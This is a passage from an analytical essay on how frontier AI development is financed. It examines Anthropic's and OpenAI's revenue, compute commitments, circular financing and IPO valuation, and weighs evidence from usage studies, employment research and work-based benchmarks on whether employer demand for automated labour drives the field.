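| Share covered by customers | none | 1% | 94% |

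In early 2025, investors paid for practically all of Anthropic's research. By early 2026, customers could pay for nearly all of it, even though the research budget was several times as large. Under the demand account, customers should cover a growing share of costs, as they did at Anthropic. The change is slower at OpenAI, where investors still pay for most of the research.

Anthropic also still had most of the money investors had given it. According to the newsletter thezvi, the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. As much as $95 billion of the total raised came from two fundraising rounds in February and May, so Anthropic had had little time to spend it. Still, if the company had been losing cash quickly, its balance would have been much lower.

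The stronger reason for doubt is that Anthropic rents its data centres. Most of the initial expense appears in the accounts of cloud companies and specialised chip-leasing firms, and Anthropic records the cost only as the capacity becomes available to it. If a cloud company spends $10 billion on a data centre that will last five years and wants a return of 10 per cent a year, it needs about $2.6 billion a year in rent. A developer whose customers cover that rent in the first year breaks even, but the cloud company still has $8.4 billion to recover and will lose money if those customers leave.

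Customers can therefore pay for the computing a developer uses now while investors risk their money on future computing. Investors have more at stake the faster a developer expands, because most of its data centres are then new or still under construction. The claim that customers now pay for progress is roughly true of Anthropic's current research costs, but not of the construction that the next few years of progress are supposed to depend on.

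### Compute commitments

Anthropic has promised to pay for much of that construction, though estimates of how much vary widely. Different counts include different contracts.

| Amount | What the count includes |
|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Minimum purchases agreed by the end of June 2026, without equipment leases |
| about $590 billion | Those purchases plus $321 billion of leases, mostly for compute, that Anthropic had signed but that had not yet begun |
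| $782–807 billion | All the deals that Anthropic named in October, including estimates, upper limits and contracts it can cancel |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total in November for purchase commitments and leases, including short-term ones |

The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, which matches the top of Tom's Hardware's range. That range includes up to $120.5 billion for chips from SpaceXAI, which Anthropic can cancel at 90 days' notice from early 2027. It also includes an estimated $125–150 billion for Google's TPU chips that suppliers have yet to deliver, and a purchase from the chipmaker AMD worth more than $20 billion but with no fixed dollar commitment. Without these three items, the total is about $517 billion, very close to Reuters's count of at least $518 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel about 80 per cent of the Reuters total or must pay it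 whether or not it uses the capacity.

Anthropic's own total is higher partly because it counts short-term rentals and deals that the prospectus does not name. Its minimum payment to Google had also risen from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion within a week. These totals can't be compared directly with annual revenue because some of the contracts run until 2045.

The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic expects to incur about $447.5 billion of the committed costs by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. The company can easily meet the first year's payments, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit. After that, the commitments average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030, well above its third-quarter run rate of $68 billion.

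If Anthropic kept earning $1.72 for each dollar of compute, as it did in the third quarter, $116 billion of compute would bring in about $200 billion a year. Reuters has reported that the company forecasts revenue of $190–200 billion for 2028. The commitments therefore look like an attempt to match supply to forecast demand. But Anthropic cannot be sure of that demand, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company that buys compute for tenfold annual growth could go bankrupt if its growth forecast is off by a year or if it grows only fivefold a year.

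### Circular financing

Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and may add up to $15 billion, while Google has invested about $23 billion and may add $20 billion. Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon at least $110 billion and Google at least $121.3 billion for computing power. Critics call such arrangements circular financing, because the money a supplier invests can return to it as revenue.

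In an extreme case, a cloud company pays a developer $10 billion for shares, and the developer spends all of it renting the cloud company's chips. The cloud company reports $10 billion of new sales, and other investors may conclude that demand for AI is booming, although no outside customer has paid anything. The cloud company may then use those sales to raise more money and build more data centres.

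Anthropic's accounts do not fit the extreme case. In the first nine months of 2026 it received $33.2 billion in revenue and spent $18.8 billion on compute, so customers' payments more than covered the compute bill. OpenAI was much closer to the extreme case in 2025. It paid Microsoft, one of its main investors, more than its entire revenue, so part of the money must have come from investors. Microsoft and SoftBank, another investor, were also customers. They paid OpenAI $303 million and $867 million respectively, together about 9 per cent of its revenue.

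Anthropic made 47 per cent of its 2025 sales, or about $2.16 billion, through Amazon and Google, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (Business Standard, 2026). A business with an Amazon cloud account, for example, can buy Claude through it. Amazon bills the business, keeps a fee and passes on the rest, so the 47 per cent is not the share that Amazon and Google bought themselves. The fees came to about $351 million, or 16 cents for each dollar of these sales.

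OpenAI has complained that counting such sales in full inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. That is an exaggeration for 2025, when subtracting the partners' fees would reduce revenue by only 8 per cent. But those fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so subtracting them could reduce revenue for that period by about a sixth. Revenue would still be more than ten times as high as a year earlier.

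Some of Anthropic's revenue from customers may also be circular, in a less visible way. Many start-ups build products on Claude and pay for it partly with venture capital. When investors fund both the developer and its customers, revenue can grow quickly before anyone outside the industry finds the products worth their price. The prospectus does not show how much revenue comes from such firms, so we need evidence about users to judge whether demand would survive a fall in investment.

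Lenders also help finance the chips Anthropic uses. In one arrangement, a company created for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chip designer Broadcom guarantees most of the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion on the day Anthropic published its prospectus. Anthropic can also borrow up to $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google through further convertible notes.

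These suppliers have ordinary commercial reasons for taking the risk. Broadcom earns money if Anthropic rents more of the chips Broadcom helps make, and Google can gain from the rent, the resale fees and its stake in Anthropic. But a single disappointment could also hurt these companies in several ways. If Anthropic's customers spent less than expected, Google could lose a tenant, some of its resale income and much of the value of its stake at the same time.

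### The November share sale

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. The initial public offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any in history, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that investors including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were to buy another $26 billion of shares privately, bringing the total to more than $107 billion.

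Anthropic received about $79.3 billion of this money by selling 956 million shares at $83 each. The other $2 billion or so of the public sale went to its seven founders, who sold some of their own shares but kept a majority of the votes.

The private placement added more investors who are also Anthropic's suppliers, but the public sale brought in many who sell nothing to the company. They paid more than the original target of $70 to $78 a share, and the price rose by 17 per cent on the first day. The Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, had fallen by more than 11 per cent since early October. So demand was still strong for shares in a developer with fast-growing revenue, even as investors became more nervous about AI in general.

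The sale, together with the cash and credit available at the end of September, gave Anthropic about $250 billion. That is a little over half of what it has committed to spend on compute by the end of 2030, and it also has to pay salaries and other costs. The sale may keep Anthropic solvent if revenue arrives a year or two late, but it can't replace that revenue.

### What investors need to happen

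A share price depends on expected future profits, so we can work backwards from it to calculate how much revenue would justify it. Peterson (2026) does this in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, using the spring fundraising rounds that valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion.

Let P be the company's price, R₀ its revenue now and R_T its revenue in year T. Revenue grows at a constant rate between the two, so in year t it is Rₜ = R₀ × (R_T / R₀)^(t/T). Let mₜ be the share of revenue left as cash after all costs, taxes and investment, r the return that investors require, and g the growth rate after year T. Peterson then finds the R_T that satisfies

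λP = Σ Rₜmₜ / (1 + r)^t + q × R_T m_T (1 + g) / [(r − g)(1 + r)^T]

The sum adds up the cash from years 1 to T, discounted because investors have to wait for it. The other term is the value of all the cash after year T. The multiplier λ allows for the company's operations being worth less than its headline price, and q allows for profits that do not last. Both are 1 in the main calculation, which covers ten years. It uses a required return of 15 per cent, growth of 2 per cent after year T, and a cash margin that rises steadily from −10 per cent to 25 per cent.

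Under these assumptions OpenAI needs revenue of $1.32 trillion in year ten, up from $24 billion at the start, or growth of 49 per cent a year for a decade. A quarter of that revenue, $330 billion, is cash. The cash from all later years is then worth about $2.6 trillion in year ten, but only about $640 billion today, because discounting at 15 per cent a year for ten years divides it by about four. Three quarters of OpenAI's value therefore comes from cash earned after 2036.

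The required revenue changes greatly with the assumptions.

| Required return | Final cash margin | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion | $2.79 trillion |
| 15% | 40% | $0.80 trillion | $0.88 trillion | $1.68 trillion |
| 10% | 25% | $0.57 trillion | $0.64 trillion | $1.21 trillion |
| 10% | 40% | $0.35 trillion | $0.39 trillion | $0.73 trillion |

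In the formula, the required return matters more than the margin. If a company has $1 of cash left over in year ten, the payments in all later years are worth about $1.94 today at a required return of 15 per cent, but $4.92 at 10 per cent. Lowering the required return makes those payments two and a half times as valuable, whereas raising the margin from 25 to 40 per cent raises their value by only 60 per cent.

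If doubts about the distant future make the cash after year ten worth only half as much, the combined revenue the two companies need rises from $2.79 trillion to $4.56 trillion. Early losses have a smaller effect. The Financial Times has reported that OpenAI privately projected a cash deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. Adding losses of that size raises its required revenue from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion.

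In the wage-bill calculation used earlier, employers pay $55 trillion a year in wages and pass on 20 per cent of their savings to AI suppliers. On those figures, AI would have to take over about 7 per cent of all paid work to produce $733 billion, and about 25 per cent to produce $2.79 trillion, assuming OpenAI and Anthropic are the only suppliers. At the price of the November share sale, about $1.5 trillion, the requirement for Anthropic alone rises to roughly $2.3 trillion under Peterson's main assumptions, or $610 billion under the most favourable ones in the table.

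Those valuations are hard to explain without huge anticipated demand, but Peterson cannot tell what investors believed. They may expect income from other sources, such as advertising or royalties on new drugs. Some also sell computing power to the companies they invest in, so they can profit even if the shares disappoint. The calculation is also compatible with the sponsor account, because conviction or patience among a few backers can substitute for a large amount of expected demand. An investor who accepts a return of 10 per cent can justify the same price with less than half the revenue needed by an investor who requires 15 per cent.

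### Google and Meta

Google and Meta finance their frontier models mainly from advertising profits. Their advertisers are customers, but they pay to reach people, not to have AI do work. Google and Meta therefore fit the sponsor account better than Anthropic does in terms of who pays, although both may expect AI to bring in revenue later.

Google and Meta have also begun to need outside money. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in October. Lenders to Google or Meta take a different risk from investors in Anthropic, because advertising profits can repay a loan even if the AI models never earn much. These companies could therefore probably keep borrowing for some time after investors lost faith in AI revenue.

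Google also benefits from Anthropic's customers. When an employer pays for Claude, some of the money goes to Google as rent for chips, and Google can spend it on Gemini, its competing model.

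## What buyers use AI for

Anthropic's customers now pay for nearly all of its research, and OpenAI's customers cover a growing part of its costs. How well this supports the view that demand for automated work drives AI development depends on who the customers are and what they buy. If thousands of employers have found a cheaper way to get work done, they would probably keep spending even after a fall in investment, but a few technology companies, or firms still trying AI out, might not.

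### Large and small customers

By the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the previous twelve months, up from more than 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them had reached $1 million and about 250 had reached $10 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Most of the growth in $100,000 customers came in 2026, since there were just over 1,500 at the end of 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

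The 11,900 organisations include more than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, and more than 30 per cent of the Global 2000, a similar worldwide list. If no company is on both lists, these make up roughly 850 of the total. The other 11,000 or so are presumably mostly smaller.

The number of customers is a poor guide to where the money comes from, however. If every customer had spent only the minimum for its size band, the total would be

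250 × $10 million + 1,650 × $1 million + 10,000 × $100,000 = $5.15 billion

The five largest customers provided about 25 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion. No customer provided more than 10 per cent, whereas in 2025 two had provided 12 per cent each.

Anthropic is becoming less dependent on its largest customers. The Indian Express reports that customers outside the top five provided 79 per cent of revenue in the third quarter, up from 64 per cent in the first. Their spending rose from about $3.0 billion to $13.4 billion, while spending by the top five doubled to about $3.6 billion. Even so, if the top five had all left and Anthropic's costs had stayed the same, its third-quarter operating loss would have been about $4.2 billion instead of $0.6 billion. Business Standard notes that many of its biggest customers have no long-term contract.

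A large customer may also be buying on behalf of many others. A company that builds a coding assistant on Claude counts as one customer, however many programmers use it. The cloud companies both buy and resell Claude. Final demand is therefore probably more widely spread than demand from direct customers.

Existing customers are also spending much more. Anthropic reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900 per cent, which means that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, counting any who left as spending nothing. It also reports that third-quarter revenue was more than twelve times that of a year earlier. If the retention rate covers all its customers, those who were already paying a year earlier provide about three quarters of revenue. This is what the demand account predicts, although one year of rapid growth doesn't show how many customers would renew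 after carefully reviewing their budgets.

Some of the revenue probably doesn't reflect ordinary demand from employers. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7–2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules.

### Dependence on coding

A developer with thousands of customers can still face a single risk if they all buy the same thing. Khaleej Times names Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, as a particular source of Anthropic's growth, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) credits the company's early focus on coding with attracting business customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) is slightly broader, attributing much of the growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work.

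None of these reports gives the share of revenue that comes from coding. In February 2026 Anthropic put Claude Code's run-rate revenue at more than $2.5 billion, about 18 per cent of the company's $14 billion total. That figure leaves out other companies' coding tools that run on Claude, so the true share was higher. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) calls the reliance on coding a concentration risk, because revenue would depend on a narrower base if business spending on coding levelled off.

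Programmers' wages are high, so heavy spending on AI for coding could reflect demand for cheaper labour. But programmers are unusually quick to adopt new software, and a computer can check much of their code by running it. Demand for coding agents may be a poor guide to what employers will pay for automated accounting or management.

### How many firms use AI

Anthropic's customers have already decided to buy AI, so we need surveys that also cover non-buyers to learn about employers in general.

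The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they use AI. In July 2026 about 22 per cent did, up from 18 per cent on the same question about eight months earlier. This figure counts every firm equally, whatever its size. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of employees whose employer uses it must be higher than 22 per cent. But a firm counts as a user whether it has automated its whole claims department or has one manager who drafts letters with a chatbot.

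An increase of four percentage points in eight months is small compared with the growth in Anthropic's revenue. Both could be true if most of the new revenue comes from firms that already used AI and now use it much more, which would also fit the retention rate.

In the consultancy McKinsey's August 2026 survey of larger companies, 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, meaning they had gone beyond trials in at least part of the business. That was up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But only 37 per cent of firms reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, no higher than a year earlier.

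This result is some evidence against the view that demand for automated work drives AI development. If firms were buying AI mainly because it saved them wages, more of them should report higher profits as they use more of it. But firms may be paying now for savings they expect next year, or competition may force them to pass the savings on to their customers. The answers also come from managers, who may not know how profits would have changed without AI, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI.

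### Tasks delegated and tasks shared

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published studies of what people ask their models to do. In the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports, Claude classifies samples of its users' conversations. It first matches each conversation to an entry in an official US list of the tasks workers do in each occupation. It then labels the conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further involvement, or as augmentation if the user works with Claude by refining a draft, learning something or having their own work checked.

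The September 2025 report covered a million conversations in the Claude app and a million exchanges through Anthropic's API, which lets businesses build Claude into their own software. Automation made up 77 per cent of business use through the API but about half of app use. Computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, accounted for 44 per cent of API use and 36 per cent of app use. In the next report, automation in the app had fallen to 45 per cent by November 2025, and augmentation made up 52 per cent.

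Businesses tend to delegate whole tasks to Claude more than individuals do, and they pay for most of its use, which supports the demand account. However, part of this difference comes from using Claude through software. When a firm's software sends Claude a document and stores the summary, the exchange counts as automation because no person is conversing with Claude, but an employee may still read and correct every summary afterwards. A delegated task is also much smaller than a job, and the firm may never have paid anyone to do it before.

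*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a working paper by OpenAI staff and academic economists, used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations. The share of messages about work fell from 47 per cent in June 2024 to 27 per cent a year later, because personal use grew much faster than use at work. Writing made up about 40 per cent of work-related messages. In about two thirds of all writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text they had supplied. Computer programming accounted for only about 4 per cent of all messages.

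Most ChatGPT use in 2025 was therefore not a substitute for paid work. But the study covers only consumer plans, not business ones. Peterson cites an OpenAI study of firms that already had ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025. The amount of text the models produced for these firms roughly quadrupled by March 2026. Some of that increase may reflect longer outputs for the same requests, since newer models often reason at length before they respond.

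Company-run usage data has several biases:

- Each developer sees only its own customers. Claude attracts programmers and ChatGPT attracts the general public, so neither sample represents all users.
- The studies count conversations or messages, not money. A chat might use 2,000 tokens, the small units of text that models process, while a coding agent works through 2 million on one assignment. At the same price per token, the agent's single session brings in as much revenue as a thousand chats.
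- Another AI model usually does the classifying, and it has to guess the purpose from the text alone.
- The companies choose what to publish. A developer that wants to attract investors, or to avoid blame for job losses, has an interest in how the results look.

These studies also classified no conversations from after 2025, and Anthropic earned about seven times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. The growth of agents since 2025 has probably moved business use further towards delegation, but the samples are too old to confirm it.

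### How demand responds to price

If buyers want cheap work, they should buy more of it as the price falls. Whether they also spend more depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. Call the elasticity ε and the price p. If the elasticity is constant and A stands for everything else that affects demand, usage is A × p^(−ε), and total spending is

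A × p^(1 − ε)

When ε is above 1, a lower price raises spending. When it is below 1, spending falls.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a December 2025 paper by the MIT economist Mert Demirer and co-authors, estimates this elasticity using records from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can buy many models. Its preliminary short-run estimate is just above 1. If the elasticity is 1.1, halving the price raises usage by 114 per cent but spending by only 7 per cent. Part of that response may be customers switching between models, in which case total demand for AI is less elastic. Anthropic's September 2025 report compared tasks and found an even weaker response, with usage about 0.3 per cent lower for each 1 per cent of extra cost.

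Demand may respond more strongly to lower prices in the long run, because firms need time to redesign their software and procedures around cheap AI. Zhang and Zhang's argument that lower prices raise total spending depends on this stronger response, and the short-run estimates give the argument little support.

Falling prices along a fixed demand curve can't explain much of the recent growth. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI fell by 97 per cent, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. With an elasticity of 1.1, such a fall would raise spending by about 42 per cent, but Anthropic's revenue grew more than twelvefold in a single year. So most of the increase must have come from a rise in A, which includes better models, greater familiarity with them and sales won from rivals.

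There is some direct evidence that buyers pay for better models. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open-weight models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April, yet Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending. Anthropic's customers therefore paid, on average, nearly twice as much as other customers for the same amount of text, and possibly far more.

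These figures fit the demand account well, since a developer that stopped improving its models would soon have little that customers would pay extra for. But the first figure may overstate how much customers value each improvement, because they have no reason to keep an old model when even a slightly better one is available at a similar price.

Price cuts can also leave developers with less money for research. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 per cent in September. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), OpenAI told investors that usage rose after it cut prices on its cheaper models. But higher usage costs more to serve and does not guarantee higher revenue.

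### Effects on employment

If employers are using AI to replace paid work, some sign of it should eventually appear in employment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University look for it in the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. They group occupations by how much of the work AI could do and track employment by age in each group. In August 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, with no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate tasks. By the August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, the gap had grown to 19 per cent.

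If two million young Americans would otherwise have held such jobs, at an average of $60,000 a year, a 19 per cent shortfall would save employers about $23 billion a year in wages, enough to pay for a good part of their spending on AI.

That assumes AI caused the whole gap, which is uncertain. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford study partly accounts for this by comparing workers within the same firm, since a general downturn should affect all of a firm's staff. But a firm that is short of money may stop hiring beginners first, even without AI.

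Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard compared firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that had not, and found a similar pattern. Junior employment fell at the adopters relative to the others, mainly because they hired fewer people rather than dismissing more. Saving on wages this way is less visible than mass layoffs and takes years to add up.

Other researchers have found little or no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than about 1 per cent. Users reported that chatbots saved them about 3 per cent of their working time. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing much faster than it had after the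 arrival of personal computers or the internet.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Young people in the most exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so a large fall in their employment would hardly affect national totals. The Danish study also covered chatbots in 2023 and 2024, before agents could do long tasks on their own. I think AI is probably replacing some junior workers, mostly through slower hiring, but the evidence does not yet show that employers in general are spending less on wages because of it.

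### More code than software

AI has also raised output less than the usage figures might suggest. In September 2026, Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang reported that AI tools had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads had not risen to match.

Weak links could explain the difference between coding and releases. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of one half, output is a weighted harmonic mean of what each task produces. Suppose writing code makes up a share s of the work of producing software and becomes 2.8 times as productive, while design, testing and review stay the same. Output is then multiplied by

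1 / (s/2.8 + 1 − s)

This equals 1.3 if s is about 36 per cent, a plausible share. The calculation shows that AI could be very good at writing code and still add much less to the amount of finished software, but it does not prove that weak links are the cause.

Customers who pay by usage are charged whether or not the AI produces anything useful, so a developer's revenue could grow for a time much faster than the value its customers receive. However, counts of public releases and downloads would miss the large amount of software that businesses write only for their own use. A bank that uses Claude to replace an old payments system might save millions without publishing any of the code.

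### Wages, software budgets and experiments

In its prospectus, Anthropic estimates that the work of knowledge workers was worth more than $40 trillion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. Anthropic bases its market estimate on the value of people's work rather than the usual measure, which is what customers already spend on a type of product. However, it describes the opportunity as making those people more productive. The estimate is of anticipated demand and does not show which budgets Anthropic's present customers are using.

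How customers pay gives only a hint of what they use AI for. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage-based charges, and most of the rest came from subscriptions. When a customer pays a subscription for each employee, as with ordinary office software, the number of employees limits revenue. Usage-based charges have no such limit, so they suit a product that does work on its own. But cloud companies have long charged this way for storage and computing without replacing anyone.

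The size of a company's AI bill also doesn't show what the company uses AI for. If a company with 50,000 employees pays Anthropic $10 million a year, it spends $200 per employee, which could easily come out of a software budget. If only its 1,000 programmers use Claude, and each costs the company $200,000 a year, the same $10 million is 5 per cent of the programmers' cost. The company could recover that money by employing 50 fewer programmers, or by keeping them all and getting 5 per cent more software, and Anthropic would receive the same amount in each case.

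| Source of the money | What we would expect to see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wage budgets | Firms that spend more on AI hire fewer people for the same work | Slower hiring of young workers in exposed jobs, but no public data link it to what each firm spends on AI |
| Software budgets | Firms cancel other software, and AI costs per employee stay at ordinary software levels | Many customers' bills are small enough, but there is little evidence on what they cancelled |
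| Experiments | Many firms see no effect on profit, and spending falls when budgets tighten | The low share of firms reporting a profit effect fits this, but Anthropic's high retention does not |

The available data therefore show that business demand is large, fairly widely spread and strongest for coding, and that businesses delegate many whole tasks. Researchers can't tell from these data what share of the revenue replaces wages. To measure it, they would need each firm's AI spending, payroll and other software bills from before and after it adopted AI.

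A change in pricing could make the answer clearer. Peterson distinguishes selling access to a model from charging for a completed result, and notes that OpenAI's finance chief has proposed charging for results. If an insurer paid $3 for each claim that an AI system settled correctly, anyone could compare that price with the cost of having a clerk settle the claim. Suppliers still pay part of the cost of making AI useful in the workplace. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027 to help customers build Claude into their operations.

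## What developers train their systems to do

If wages drive AI development, developers should put most of their effort into the work employers spend the most on, such as management, administration and sales, rather than into sponsors' own aims, such as automating research. Developers publish little about what they train their systems on, so outsiders have to infer it from the tests developers choose, the training material they buy and the plans they announce.

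Even a company that cared only about profit would not simply follow the wage bill, because some work is much harder to train for. Let W be the wages employers pay for one kind of work, a the extra share of it that a training project would automate, s the supplier's share of the saved wages, and K the project's cost. The project's yearly revenue per dollar of cost is

(W × a × s) / K

The demand account is compatible with some skew towards work that is easy to train for. Suppose employers pay programmers $600 billion a year and managers $1.4 trillion, and developers keep 20 per cent of what employers save. A $1 billion project that automates another 5 per cent of programming earns $6 billion a year, or $6 for each dollar spent. A $2 billion project that automates 1 per cent of management earns $2.8 billion a year, or $1.40 for each dollar spent. A developer would start with programming, although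 employers spend more than twice as much on managers.

### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most "economically valuable work". OpenAI adopted this definition in 2018, when it was a nonprofit with no product to sell. The definition shows that OpenAI's leaders measured success by paid work, but it is not evidence of demand from employers.

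In 2025 OpenAI built a test around the same idea, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. Workers in these 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a quote for a client. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

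A developer that followed wages would choose its targets in almost exactly this way. At the launch, graders rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. By February 2026 the top score was 74 per cent, according to Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). They warn that each task comes with all the relevant information and allows no follow-up questions, so they expect that even a model with a perfect score would change how people do these jobs without replacing them.

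OpenAI still uses this kind of test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal version with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. But the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had scored about 45 Elo points below an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an outside adaptation of the original test (Artificial Analysis, 2026). With that gap, a judge would prefer the older model's work about 56 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra took about half as many steps per task, so OpenAI may have traded some quality for lower cost. Customers might welcome that trade, so the drop does not show that OpenAI had lost interest in office work.

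The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects. It contains 240 projects, mostly ones freelancers had already completed for clients, including animations, floor plans and product designs. The average project took a professional 29 hours and cost $633. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the professional's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, put the best result at 16.1 per cent by July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5.

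Part of the increase came from better test conditions. Agents originally had one hour per project but now have up to 24, and a second agent criticises their drafts. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount each time and succeeded on 15.8 per cent of projects, each acceptable result would still cost about $950, roughly 50 per cent more than the average freelancer charged. A client who knew in advance which projects the agent could do would pay far less.

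The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built the index with Scale AI, a data company, and neither develops frontier models. The scores are therefore better evidence of how well developers' training carries over to paid work in general than of what developers are aiming at. The index excludes back-end programming and leans towards design and video, so a sixfold rise in scores in a year suggests that the benefits of training extend well beyond code.

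### Training environments

Developers also use tests like these to train models, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. Agents often train in a simulated workplace, called an environment, which might contain a copy of an accounting program, a mailbox and a folder of invoices. The model repeatedly attempts an assignment, such as listing the overdue invoices. A checking program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps that led to high scores more likely. This works well only if someone can write a reliable checker, which is easy for a list of overdue invoices but hard for a decision about which supplier to drop.

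Start-ups build such environments and sell them to developers. In September 2025 the technology site TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. A simulated accounts office has few uses besides training AI systems to do accounts work, so buying one is better evidence of a developer's aims than a sentence in a charter. But TechCrunch also reported that Mechanize, the company that wants to automate the whole economy, had started by selling environments for coding.

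There is little public information about which other jobs these start-ups cover, but some comes from GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. Fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote its tasks, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish report. The test covers 11 fields, and the partners listed on SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* include at least three that specialise in chip design, an occupation that accounts for a tiny share of wages. However, SemiAnalysis became known for its research on the chip industry, so its partners may not be typical of the market.

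Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) also argue in *GDPx* that it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, roughly as OpenAI did. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where very capable models bring a high return, so their test omits government, real estate and insurance. It includes finance, law and AI research. If they are right, the size of an occupation's wage bill would be a poor guide to demand for frontier models, because a cheaper model would be good enough for much of the work. When the test launched, the best model scored only 12 per cent and no model passed any legal task, so the return in some of these fields is still hypothetical.

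OpenAI has described some of its training for office work. IBTimes UK reports that the company trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents, and adapted a version for lawyers. OpenAI's launch page for the previous model, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises that the model can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise calendars. Erdil and Barnett had advised developers to pursue this sort of task.

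### The skew towards programming

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison of benchmarks and jobs in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* They gathered 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks in total, and used a language model to match a sample of about 10,300 tasks to an official list of 1,016 American occupations. Human reviewers agreed with about nine in ten of the matches they checked.

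Computer and mathematical work, mainly programming, dominates the benchmarks but accounts for only 7.6 per cent of employment by the study's count. The table gives figures for three other fields where most work is also digital.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
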